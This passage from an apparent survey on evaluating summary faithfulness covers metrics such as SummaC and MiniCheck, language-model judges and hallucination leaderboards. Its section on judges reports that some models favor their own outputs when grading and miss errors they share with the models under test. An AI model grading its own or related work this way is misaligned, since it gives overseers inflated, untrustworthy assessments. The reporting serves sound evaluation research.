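A correlation doesn't show how often a metric classifies a summary correctly. Researchers can measure this by setting a *threshold*, treating every summary that scores above it as faithful, and comparing the results with human labels. Plain accuracy is misleading when most summaries are faithful. If 90 out of 100 summaries are faithful, a checker that labels them all faithful is right 90% of the time but catches no errors.

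*Balanced accuracy* gives the two groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faithful summaries approved + share of unfaithful summaries flagged).

The checker that approves everything has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (100% + 0%), or 50%, the same as guessing. Another checker might approve 81 of the 90 faithful summaries and flag 6 of the 10 unfaithful ones. Its plain accuracy is lower, at 87%, but its balanced accuracy is ½ × (90% + 60%), or 75%.

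A checker can score 75% even when most of the summaries it flags are faithful. This one flags 15 summaries, nine of them faithful. Anyone using it to filter outputs would need to know both the share of unfaithful summaries it catches and the share of faithful ones it passes, not just the average of the two.

Laban and colleagues used balanced accuracy to compare metrics on six collections of news summaries. SummaC-Conv scored 74.4%, the simpler version of SummaC 72.1%, QuestEval 69.4%, FactCC 62.8% and FEQA 58.7%. FactCC scored 75.9% on the collection built by its own developers but only 57.6% on the XSum summaries, as expected from its training data. SummaC processed over 430 documents a minute, while the two question-answering metrics, QuestEval and FEQA, processed between 20 and 35.

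### Do the two families find different errors?

TRUE pools more than 100,000 labeled examples from 11 collections, which cover summaries, dialogue, fact-checking and paraphrases. It evaluates metrics by *ROC AUC*, which doesn't require a threshold. ROC AUC is the probability that a metric gives a higher score to a randomly chosen faithful text than to a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so 50% is chance. The table gives averages over nine of the collections, because SummaC's entailment model was trained on data from the other two.

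| Method | Average ROC AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of the next three methods | 86.0 |
| Entailment model with 11 billion parameters, on whole texts | 81.5 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 81.4 |
| Q², question answering with 11-billion-parameter models | 80.7 |
| QuestEval | 71.4 |
| FactCC | 66.7 |
| Word overlap with the source | 63.8 |

The best entailment and question-answering metrics performed almost equally well, and combining them scored 4.5 points higher than the best single method, so they evidently make partly different mistakes. The gap between Q² and QuestEval, both question-answering metrics, is much larger than the gap between the best metrics of each type. Q² used very large models for the time and compared answers by entailment, so it need not treat "two people" and "two visitors" as a mismatch.

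Laban and colleagues' experiments help explain the result for whole texts, which seems to contradict the case for comparing sentences in pairs. For an entailment model trained on one standard dataset, splitting both texts into sentences raised the simpler version's score from 56% to 70%. Also training the model on VitaminC, which has examples based on edits to Wikipedia, largely removed the need for splitting, since the score was then 72% with or without it.

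In TRUE, the metrics performed worse on texts longer than about 200 words, which is short for a news article. The three best methods also all missed a subtle error in a claim that "philately" is a French word, when the source calls it the English version of the French word *philatélie*. Some apparent failures were errors in the test labels, including 35 of 80 reviewed cases in which all three methods had been marked wrong.

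Even word overlap can score well, depending on the dataset. On one dataset of dialogue responses, it scored 86.4, while the large entailment model scored 82.6. Unfaithful responses in that dataset shared far fewer words with the source than faithful ones did, so word overlap was enough to tell most of them apart.

### Older summaries and the choice of threshold

A metric can also look good because it is tested on crude errors. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine collections of labeled news summaries into a benchmark called AggreFact and sorted the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. About 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries came from the oldest group, which includes the pointer-generator. Even the newest group consisted of models that are now old, such as BART and T5.

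The table shows balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail for five metrics. QAFactEval is a question-answering metric, and DAE checks the grammatical links between words.

| Metric | Oldest systems, separate thresholds | Newest systems, separate thresholds | Newest systems, single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 61.6 | 67.8 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 70.3 | 61.0 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 76.3 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
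| DAE | 69.7 | 59.4 | 65.4 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 63.7 | 70.2 |

With separate thresholds, the five metrics scored about 10 points lower on average on summaries from the newest systems than on those from the oldest. QAFactEval dropped from first place to fourth. Tang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the obvious errors in older summaries, such as repetition, being easier to detect. An average over all the summaries would mostly reflect how well a metric finds errors that newer systems no longer make.

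Results on XSum were mixed, and some metrics did slightly better on the newest summaries than on the oldest. The kind of error didn't fully explain the differences between collections either. QuestEval flagged 72% of CNN/DailyMail summaries whose only error was an invented name or noun phrase, but only 41% of such XSum summaries. Most of these summaries came from older systems.

The last two columns cover the same newest group of summaries with different thresholds. For the next-to-last column, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each metric on each collection, using other labeled summaries from that collection. For the last column, they used one threshold per metric across all collections. With this change, SummaC-Conv fell from first to last, and QuestEval rose from second to first, although its lead over QAFactEval was within the margin of error.

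An invented example shows why one threshold may not suit two collections. Suppose a metric gives these scores:

| Collection | Faithful summaries | Unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| XSum | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Thresholds of 0.8 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.4 for XSum would separate the two groups perfectly. A single threshold of 0.6 would approve every CNN/DailyMail summary and reject every XSum summary, for a balanced accuracy of 50% on each. Tang and colleagues also found higher average thresholds on CNN/DailyMail for every metric when they used real scores. CNN/DailyMail summaries copy more from the source, so even a small departure from the source's wording may signal an error.

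### Specialized checkers on newer outputs

MiniCheck introduced LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark with more recent outputs. It combines 10 collections and has about 13,000 test claims, most of them sentences written by language models. The sources include news, interviews, meetings and web pages. Some collections are not closed-domain, because a model answered from memory and researchers later found documents to check the answer against.

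The main comparison sets the threshold at the middle of each metric's range, usually 0.5, without any tuning. A second comparison chooses a threshold for each collection. The figures are average balanced accuracy:

| Checker | Fixed threshold | Tuned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, which gives a direct verdict | 75.3 | n/a |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7 | 75.1 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 |
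| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9 | 70.4 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 69.4 |
| DAE | 64.9 | 68.5 |
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1 | 71.3 |

Tuning the threshold raised SummaC-Conv's score by 9.2 points and moved it from last to third among the six specialized checkers. MiniCheck gained only 0.4 points. The fixed-threshold column is the better guide for anyone checking a new kind of document, because they usually won't have labeled examples for tuning.

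MiniCheck nearly matched the GPT-4 of early 2024, and checking the whole test set cost about $0.24 with MiniCheck, compared with $107 with GPT-4. Splitting each sentence into separate facts before checking lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points and would have made it two to four times as expensive to run. A model trained to check every claim in a sentence may therefore not need the claims separated first.

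Metrics can perform poorly on some datasets despite higher average scores. MiniCheck scored 85% on one set of long answers based on retrieved documents, but only 59% on answers to questions written by experts, and GPT-4 did no better on the latter. With a fixed threshold, AlignScore scored 52% on the CNN/DailyMail summaries, barely better than guessing.

Seo and colleagues described a later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck as the state of the art among specialized checkers in 2025, and it was the only specialized checker they compared with general-purpose models. Its clearest weakness was on claims that require several steps of reasoning, where it scored well below OpenAI's o1 when o1 was given worked examples in the prompt. Training a small checker on artificial examples of such reasoning improved its results on these claims without making it worse on others.

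Small checkers therefore still had room to improve in 2025, and they are cheap enough to check every sentence of a large volume of text. General-purpose models have become much stronger and cheaper since the 2024 comparison with GPT-4, so that comparison doesn't show which kind of checker is the better choice today.

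## Language models as judges of faithfulness

A *language-model judge* is a general-purpose model that receives a source, an output and written instructions, and decides whether the source supports the output. It needs no special training, so researchers can change what counts as support by editing the prompt. OpenAI had GPT-4 classify outputs this way in 2023, and judges have since made it practical to compare models on far more outputs than people could read.

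In tests from 2026, the better judges agreed with people about as closely as careful annotators agree with each other. But even a judge that agrees this closely can accept overstated claims, overlook part of the evidence, or flag a claim for the wrong reason.

### How the prompt divides the work

With the simplest prompt, the model gives one verdict on the whole output, as in the study by Atasoy and colleagues. This takes a single call and is enough for the strict rule, but it doesn't show how many errors the output contains.

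Judging one sentence at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did, locates errors better, but the judge has to read the source again for every sentence, and a sentence that begins with "It" may not make sense alone.

A claim-based judge first splits the output into separate statements and then checks each of them. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, uses the usual score:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims.

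Its prompt lets the judge rely on general knowledge as well as the supplied text. The judge could accept "Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower" in a summary of the tower article even if the article doesn't say so, so the score mixes faithfulness with factuality.

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers that quote medical guidelines, uses a stricter prompt. The judge may use only the quotation as evidence, and it must mark the whole claim as contradicted if any one point is contradicted. If it can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one less favorable to the claim. Rules like these settle many disputed cases in advance, but the tie-breaking rule also raises the measured hallucination rate.

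### One sentence, claim by claim

Suppose a summary of the tower article contains this sentence:

> The tower closed on Monday because a sign hurt two visitors, and the operator expects to reopen it on Friday.

A model might split it into three claims and check them against the article:

| Extracted claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The tower closed on Monday. | Supported |
| A sign hurt two visitors. | Supported |
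| The operator expects to reopen the tower on Friday. | Contradicted |

The score is 2/3, so the sentence is unfaithful under the strict rule. That verdict is right, but splitting the sentence into claims removed the word "because". According to the article, strong winds closed the tower, so the sentence also gives a false cause, which none of the claims includes. If the summary had given Wednesday instead of Friday, all three claims would pass and the judge would approve the sentence despite the false cause.

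Splitting can also make a faithful sentence look wrong. From "the operator expects to reopen the tower on Wednesday", a model might extract "the tower will reopen on Wednesday", which a careful judge should reject.

### RefChecker

*REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) used a model to rewrite each response as *triplets* of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (tower, expected to reopen on, Friday). A second model labeled each triplet as supported, contradicted or neither. To test the method, people labeled about 11,000 triplets from 2,100 responses by seven models, including InstructGPT.

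Extraction was the easier step. When people checked 30 responses, they found that 98% of GPT-4's triplets were accurate, but the triplets covered only 92% of the claims, so the other 8% would never have reached the checker.

For responses based on a clean supplied text, GPT-4 labeled 80% of the triplets correctly, and AlignScore, a small entailment model, labeled 84% correctly. With the three labels weighted equally, both scored only about 58 out of 100, so they did much worse on the rarer labels. Claude 2 often marked a claim as contradicted when the text didn't mention it, because it relied on its own knowledge. This mistake barely changes a hallucination rate that counts both labels, but a judge that relies on its own knowledge can also mark a true claim as supported when the text doesn't mention it.

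Checking triplets scored about 10 points higher than checking whole responses and 5 points higher than checking sentences. The human annotators also labeled triplets, which may have favored that unit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that triplets can omit essential context. Their example is (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

### Factored Verification and the two-thirds guess

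In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) checked summaries of academic papers for Elicit, which makes a research assistant. Their method also splits a summary into claims. A model estimates the probability that the source supports each claim, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the whole summary is faithful.

On HaluEval's news summaries, ChatGPT was right 71% of the time when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, and 63% when it listed and checked all the claims in one prompt. Separate prompts barely helped GPT-4, which was right 76.2% of the time with them and 75.5% when it reasoned about the whole summary.

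George and Stuhlmüller then had models answer 200 research questions, each from the abstracts of eight papers. To save money, they checked whole sentences instead of extracted claims. The automatic judges flagged an average of 1.26 hallucinations per GPT-4 summary.

The two researchers checked about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. Their best guess was therefore that the true hallucination rate was two thirds of the reported rate, or 0.84 hallucinations per GPT-4 summary.

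The guess corrects for false alarms but assumes that the judge missed no hallucinations, and the sample is too small to show that. If 50 of the inspected verdicts were "supported" and none were wrong, the error rate for such verdicts could still be as high as about 6%. If a summary has ten checked sentences and 5% of those the judge approves are actually unsupported, the missed errors would add 0.44 hallucinations and bring the total back to about 1.28, almost exactly the reported rate.

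The researchers also saw GPT-4's criticisms, and wrote that they would probably have missed many of the subtler errors without them. The criticisms may also have persuaded them in some doubtful cases. The adjustment has even less support for Claude's summaries, because ChatGPT judged those and the researchers checked only GPT-4's verdicts by hand.

### What newer judges achieve

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared claim-based and whole-summary judging on four collections of summaries. The table gives average balanced accuracy. The researchers tried two prompts for whole-summary judging, and the last column shows each model's better result.

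| Judge | Separate claims | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.3 | 74.4 |
| o3-mini | 72.1 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 77.4 |

Splitting the summary helped the smallest model and hurt the other three, even compared with the worse of the two whole-summary prompts. The 2023 results had suggested the same pattern. Splitting simplifies the task, which helps a weak judge, but it also removes context, so a strong judge may lose more than it gains.

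Judges from 2026 do better, although the tests aren't directly comparable. In the study by Kochelka and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 agreed with people fairly closely (weighted kappa 0.76). On Chinese legal research reports, the judge in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) agreed with an expert's labels (kappa 0.82).

*GANDR* (2026) describes a judge that splits legal answers into claims and checks each one. Two annotators with legal training labeled 148 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. They found fault with about 80% of the claims the judge had flagged, and the judge had flagged 87.5% of all the claims they faulted. The annotators saw only the extracted claims, so the test couldn't detect information lost when the answers were split. The sample also had equal numbers of each verdict. If the judge approves most claims in ordinary use, it will catch a smaller share of the errors there, because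 approved claims, including the errors it misses, will make up more of the total.

### Showing the judge human annotations

Tamber and colleagues also developed *FaithJudge*, which gives the judge annotated summaries of the same passage as examples. To judge one of FaithBench's ten summaries of a passage, it puts the other nine into the prompt, along with the marked words, their labels and the relevant parts of the source.

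With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on the clearly faithful and clearly unwanted cases, compared with 68.8% for the best judge without examples. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and 27 of the 203 faithful ones. The disputed cases remained difficult. FaithJudge flagged 38 of the 67 "questionable" summaries and 34 of the 84 "benign" ones.

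Models often make the same mistake on the same passage, so the examples can help the judge locate errors. They also show where the annotators drew the line between an acceptable inference and a hallucination. The examples help only with articles that people have already annotated. FaithJudge can test a new model on old articles, but a company checking answers about a customer's new contract has no such examples. If annotators made the same mistake on several summaries, the judge may copy it and score higher as a result.

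These detection and false-alarm rates can make a judge underestimate the hallucination rate in one collection and overestimate it in another. On the clear cases in FaithBench, FaithJudge reported a rate of 58%, while the human labels gave 66%. If only 10% of summaries had hallucinations, the correction formula for human labels implies that the same judge would report about 20%. That estimate assumes the same false-alarm rate, which would probably be lower on easier articles.

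### The wording of the prompt

A judge's accuracy depends on how the prompt is worded. With HaluEval's original prompt, GPT-4 was right only 31% of the time, worse than guessing, although it reached 76% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Newer models are less sensitive to wording, but Llama 3.3 70B still scored 67% on FaithBench with one whole-summary prompt and 59% with another.

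*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judges notice overstatement. Its test, ForceBench, has 198 pairs of claims. Each pair has one claim that a passage supports and one that slightly overstates the same passage. For example, one passage says that men "may have been" more susceptible to a historical plague, and the overstated claim says that they were. A judge passes a pair only if it gives the supported claim a higher score.

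Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed 47.2% of the pairs when the prompt asked only whether the passage supported the claim. They failed 24.5% when it also asked whether the claim was stronger than the evidence. A short version of the second prompt that didn't name the kinds of overstatement worked equally well, while a prompt with irrelevant criteria raised the failure rate to 50.9%. The improvement therefore came from asking about strength, not from the prompt's length.

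Most failures on this test are ties. With the stricter prompt, each claim got a score of 1 or 0. Judging by the published averages, a judge ranked the overstated claim higher in only about one of the 194 failures, and in the rest it gave both claims the same score or no usable reply. Simple word overlap failed on only 33% of the pairs, fewer than the judges with the plain prompt, because its finely graded scores seldom tie. This result therefore doesn't mean that counting words is a better way to judge support.

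Stricter wording can increase false rejections. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations so that they named the wrong case or the wrong page. When models missed a wrong page, they accepted the citation because its topic matched. Telling them to check the cited page made them catch more of the altered citations, but also reject more of the correct ones.

### Favoring relatives and sharing their errors

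Many studies have found that judges favor their own outputs, though most measured general quality rather than faithfulness. A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with independent judgments of the same answers. After a similar adjustment, *Play Favorites* (2025) still found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own outputs. GPT and Claude judges also tended to favor outputs from their own model families, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own outputs.

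Hiding the models' names does little to stop judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding authorship removed only about 8% of the bias. One explanation, from earlier research summarized in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), is that judges prefer text they find predictable, and a model's own writing is predictable to it.

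The evidence is more mixed for faithfulness. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge one another's outputs using FaithJudge's annotated examples. The table shows how many of each model's 511 outputs the judges flagged.

| Model under test | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
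| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself first. Llama may have been slightly lenient towards itself, since its own outputs received 40% of the flags it gave but 48% and 55% of the flags the other two judges gave. Differences in strictness between judges had a much larger effect. For the same outputs and with the same method, o3-mini's hallucination rate was 6% when Gemini was the judge and 18% when Llama was.

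A judge can also miss the same errors as the model it evaluates, even when it doesn't favor that model. George and Stuhlmüller had ChatGPT criticize its own summaries and then revise them. Hallucinations per summary fell from 0.97 to 0.66 when ChatGPT was the judge, but rose from 0.89 to 0.98 when GPT-4 was. The revision had removed problems ChatGPT could detect, but these were apparently not the ones GPT-4 detected. Both models are old, but anyone who uses a judge to correct or train a model still needs a different judge to measure the result.

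Combining several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In FaithJudge's tests, a majority vote of three models had higher balanced accuracy than o3-mini alone on one set of news summaries (88.0% vs. 84.9%), but lower on question answering (83.8% vs. 85.4%).

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most validations record whether a judge flagged an output, but not why. If a judge flagged the example sentence about the tower because of "Monday", its verdict would count as correct, even though "Monday" is right and the errors are elsewhere.

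*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) scored judges by their stated reasons. In the November study, the judges had to decide whether a newer technical standard had replaced the one cited in an answer, which is a narrower question than faithfulness. They received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some conditions they also received a line from a register of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the register's entries, and for a deleted entry, the register listed the replaced document as still in force.

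The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations with deleted entries each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete register | With a warning that the register was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges had the same documents in every condition, but with the register they missed errors they had caught without it, mostly without comment. Changing "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded" didn't help them catch these errors again. With the warning, three judges again caught most of them, but also again raised false alarms about documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The warning seems to have made these judges go back to the documents rather than weigh them against the register.

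Shah and colleagues tested each judge on only 24 such citations, all from one collection of internet standards, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain. But the drop recurred for every judge when they deleted a different random half of the entries. The drop is a reason for caution when a judge of faithfulness receives a reference answer or an earlier verdict along with the source, because the judge may check the output against that answer or verdict instead of the source.

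Taking the judges' stated reasons into account also changed the results. Given only the documents, Gemini objected to 22 of 48 correct answers, but it never said that the cited standard was out of date. In a pilot, an older model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, nearly as many as the leading judges. But it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents for a date when they were still in force. Its detection rate alone would not have shown that it was objecting to old documents without comparing the dates.

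In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar weakness across several kinds of evaluation. A sound judge changes its verdict when an edit affects the quality under test, but not when the edit changes only the style. Judges with high stability scored 0.945 out of 1 for ignoring irrelevant edits, but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. Two such judges may agree only because neither reacts to the error.

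### When a model judge is worth using

The argument for using language models as judges is mainly about scale. A person may need many minutes to check one summary, and George and Stuhlmüller reported only 38% agreement between non-expert contractors on unsupported claims. A model can check every claim against a long source without tiring or skipping to the end. Its verdicts can also be fairly stable. When Shah and colleagues accidentally ran one set of 72 items twice, 30 replies changed, but only one changed in whether it caught the error. Model judges can still be expensive, and Kochelka and colleagues rejected their most accurate one because it would have cost too much to run on about 100,000 texts.

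A language model judge repeats its errors across the whole collection, so judging more outputs makes the estimated hallucination rate more precise but not more accurate. If the judge shares those errors with one of the models under test, the comparison between models is also biased. Checking the judge against human labels doesn't fully solve this, because missing the same hallucinations as the annotators raises the judge's score.

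How much a judge's errors matter depends on how it is used. A judge can still save a human checker a lot of time if only two thirds of its flags are correct. A judge used to rank models must be about equally accurate on all of them. Estimating an absolute hallucination rate is the most demanding use, because it requires good estimates of how often the judge misses errors and raises false alarms on the kind of text being evaluated.

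### What a sound validation reports

A validation of a judge should report the exact prompt and model version, and test them on outputs that weren't used to write the prompt. These outputs should also resemble those the judge will see in use. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes an automatic step for accepting citations as real, which passed a check on earlier data but failed on the study's own collection.

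The people labeling the examples should not see the judge's verdicts. At least two of them should label the same examples, since their agreement shows how much of the judge's disagreement with them could be due to unclear cases. They need to review outputs the judge approved as well as those it flagged. For a claim-based judge, some of them should also compare the extracted claims with the output they came from, to find what the extraction left out.

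Results for a judge should include separate counts of missed errors and false alarms, as well as overall agreement. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which tested judges on a related task, GPT-5 agreed with people on 93.8% of 130 cases (kappa 0.18), but it identified only one of the eight cases where people hadn't answered "yes".

If the goal is to compare models, these counts should be separate for each model tested, including any from the judge's own family. A sample of the judge's reasons and its results on pairs of outputs that differ by one small error would help show whether the judge is responding to the error itself.

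## What current benchmarks report and why their rates differ

Current benchmarks mostly use automatic judges, and they report very different rates for the same model. One example is Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, runs a leaderboard on which 13.6% of the model's summaries failed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested it on long answers about a supplied document, and 31.0% failed. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) had it answer difficult questions and cite sources from memory, and its average hallucination rate was 61.9%.

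| | Vectara | FACTS Grounding | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | About 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens | Documents of up to 32,000 tokens | None supplied |
| Instruction | Summarize using only the passage | Answer using only the document | Cite a source for each factual claim |
| Unit of judgment | Whole summary | Whole response | Single claim, or whole response for code |
| Judge | Vectara's own detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini, with text it finds online |
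| Refusals and thin answers | Refusals left out | Counted as failures | A refusal adds no claims |
| Gemini 3 Pro's rate | 13.6% | 31.0% | 61.9% |

HalluHard's rate is the highest because the model was given no source, so most of the test is not closed-domain. The unit of judgment doesn't explain the high rate, because counting single claims instead of whole responses should lower a rate. If a response makes ten claims and errors are independent, a 31% failure rate for whole responses corresponds to errors in fewer than 4% of claims.

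The results in the table date from between November 2025 and February 2026, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones tested.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding with 1,719 examples. Each has a document, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. One request is to explain how window-washing robots work and what they mean for people who do that job. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. Contractors wrote the requests and avoided any that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning, so the difficulty of the problem usually doesn't explain a failure. Documents can have up to 32,000 tokens, but many are much shorter. The four examples that Cheng and colleagues print have between about 900 and 2,100 tokens.

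The second version, from December 2025, has the same prompts but new judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each check whether the document supports every claim in a response, and the score is the average of their verdicts. They also check whether the response addresses the request. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell and the model answers only that the company faced challenges, the answer is faithful but counts as inaccurate. This requirement stops a model from scoring well by saying little, but the failures therefore include some answers with no hallucination.

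| Model | FACTS Grounding score, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 36.2% |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about 2 points. A newer model isn't always more faithful by this measure. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall FACTS ranking averages the grounding score, which is the only one that measures closed-domain hallucination, with scores for questions about images, questions answered from memory and questions that need a web search. Gemini 3 Pro came first in that ranking despite its lower grounding score.

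The two judges also rank second and third. Each supplied half of the verdicts on its own responses, so some favoritism is possible. The judges are unlikely to simply favor their own developers' models, because GPT-5.1 and o3 have low scores.

### What a change of judges did to the scores

Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 responses that people had already labeled. The published percentages imply that people found 68 of the responses unfaithful and 252 faithful, and they also imply the counts for each judge. The first three judges in the table scored the original version of the benchmark, and the last two score the current one.

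| Judge | Unfaithful responses caught (of 68) | Faithful responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 10 | 3 | 4% |
| GPT-4o (old) | 20 | 29 | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 19 | 54 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 33 | 42 | 23% |
| GPT-5 (new) | 46 | 69 | 36% |

On average, the old judges flagged 14% of the responses, the new ones flagged 30%, and people flagged 21%. The new judges correctly flag more than twice as many unfaithful responses as the old ones, but they also wrongly flag about twice as many faithful ones.

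The published scores changed by a similar factor. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects developer-reported scores, lists 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the benchmark's second version, so the failure rate rose from 12.2% to 25.8% on the same prompts. The preview may have differed slightly from the model tested later, but the stricter judges are enough to explain the whole change.

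The false alarms also limit how high a model can score. The new judges wrongly flagged an average of 22% of faithful responses, so a model that never hallucinated would score only about 78% if the judges made mistakes at the same rate on its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro would then be close to the maximum. With the earlier correction formula, its 25.8% failure rate becomes a true rate of about 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro's 31.0% becomes about 25%.

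The same correction gives o3 an impossible true hallucination rate of more than 100%, because its failure rate of 63.8% is higher than the new judges' average detection rate of 58%. Either the judges made different mistakes on o3's responses, or o3 lost many points for answers with too little detail. In both cases, the corrected figures for the other models are only rough, and the scores are more reliable as a ranking than as hallucination rates. Even the ranking assumes that the judges treat all models alike.

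### Vectara's old and new test sets

Vectara replaced its test set in late 2025 because the leading models had become hard to tell apart. The old set had 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN/DailyMail news articles. In an August 2025 copy of the leaderboard, in Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than two years old, had a hallucination rate of 1.9%, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5 and 4.8% for Claude 4 Opus. The rates covered only the 831 documents that every model had summarized, so the margin of error for GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 0.9 percentage points.

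The new set has about 7,700 articles, from news stories to a technical manual for a computer chip. Both versions use Vectara's detector, a model called HHEM that gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. On the new leaderboard, a summary with a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Several models appear on both lists:

| Model | Old test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
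| GPT-5 | 1.4% with high reasoning effort, 4.9% with minimal | Over 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had half the hallucination rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the old summarization test, but at least three times Flash-Lite's rate on the new one a few months later.

The articles and the prompt changed at the same time, and Vectara may have updated the detector too, so the table doesn't show how much each change affected the rates. Within the new test, where every article has the same prompt and detector, Vectara found higher rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher rates for longer articles. Longer and more complex articles therefore explain at least part of the increase. The new prompt probably doesn't, since it is stricter than the old one and forbids inference.

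Longer articles also allow longer summaries, which have more chances to fail under the strict rule. The new prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, or 6,400 tokens for the longest articles. On the old test, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort wrote summaries averaging 96 words. At the same error rate per word, its summaries would need to average about 720 words for its hallucination rate to rise from 1.4% to 10%. The small change for Flash-Lite also suggests that longer sources don't affect all models equally.

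Vectara notes that several reasoning models have hallucination rates above 10%. But reasoning doesn't always make summaries less faithful. On the old test, GPT-5 did better with high reasoning effort than with minimal. Fan and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning tended to write longer, more detailed responses, which may partly explain the high rates.

The new test also treats refusals differently. The old test dropped a document for every model if any one model refused to summarize it. Each model's rate now covers only the articles it summarized, and a separate *answer rate* gives the share it summarized. Vectara's list of the best 25 models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. A model with an answer rate of 95% and a hallucination rate of 3.3% could have had a hallucination rate of about 8% if it had also attempted the articles it refused and hallucinated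 on all of them. The answer rate therefore matters when two models' hallucination rates are only a few points apart.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells the detector and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and in August 2025 its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, ranked fifth with a rate of 0.9%. Keeping the new articles private stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from rechecking the verdicts. None of this shows that the ranking is wrong, but a model may rank highly partly because its style suits the detector, and there is no second judge to check the results against.

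### When the model has to find its own sources

HalluHard is at the edge of the closed-domain category. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a language model acting as the user asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in the programming tasks, the judge takes up to five claims from each response and looks for two kinds of failure:

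- A *reference failure* means that the cited source doesn't exist or that its details are wrong.
- A *content failure* means that the source doesn't support the claim.

In one example, a model correctly cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but wrote that the test covers knowledge that changes over time. The paper requires questions whose answers do not change. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have missed the error.

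On the research questions, web search reduced both kinds of failure:

| Model | Reference failures | Content failures | Claims with either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
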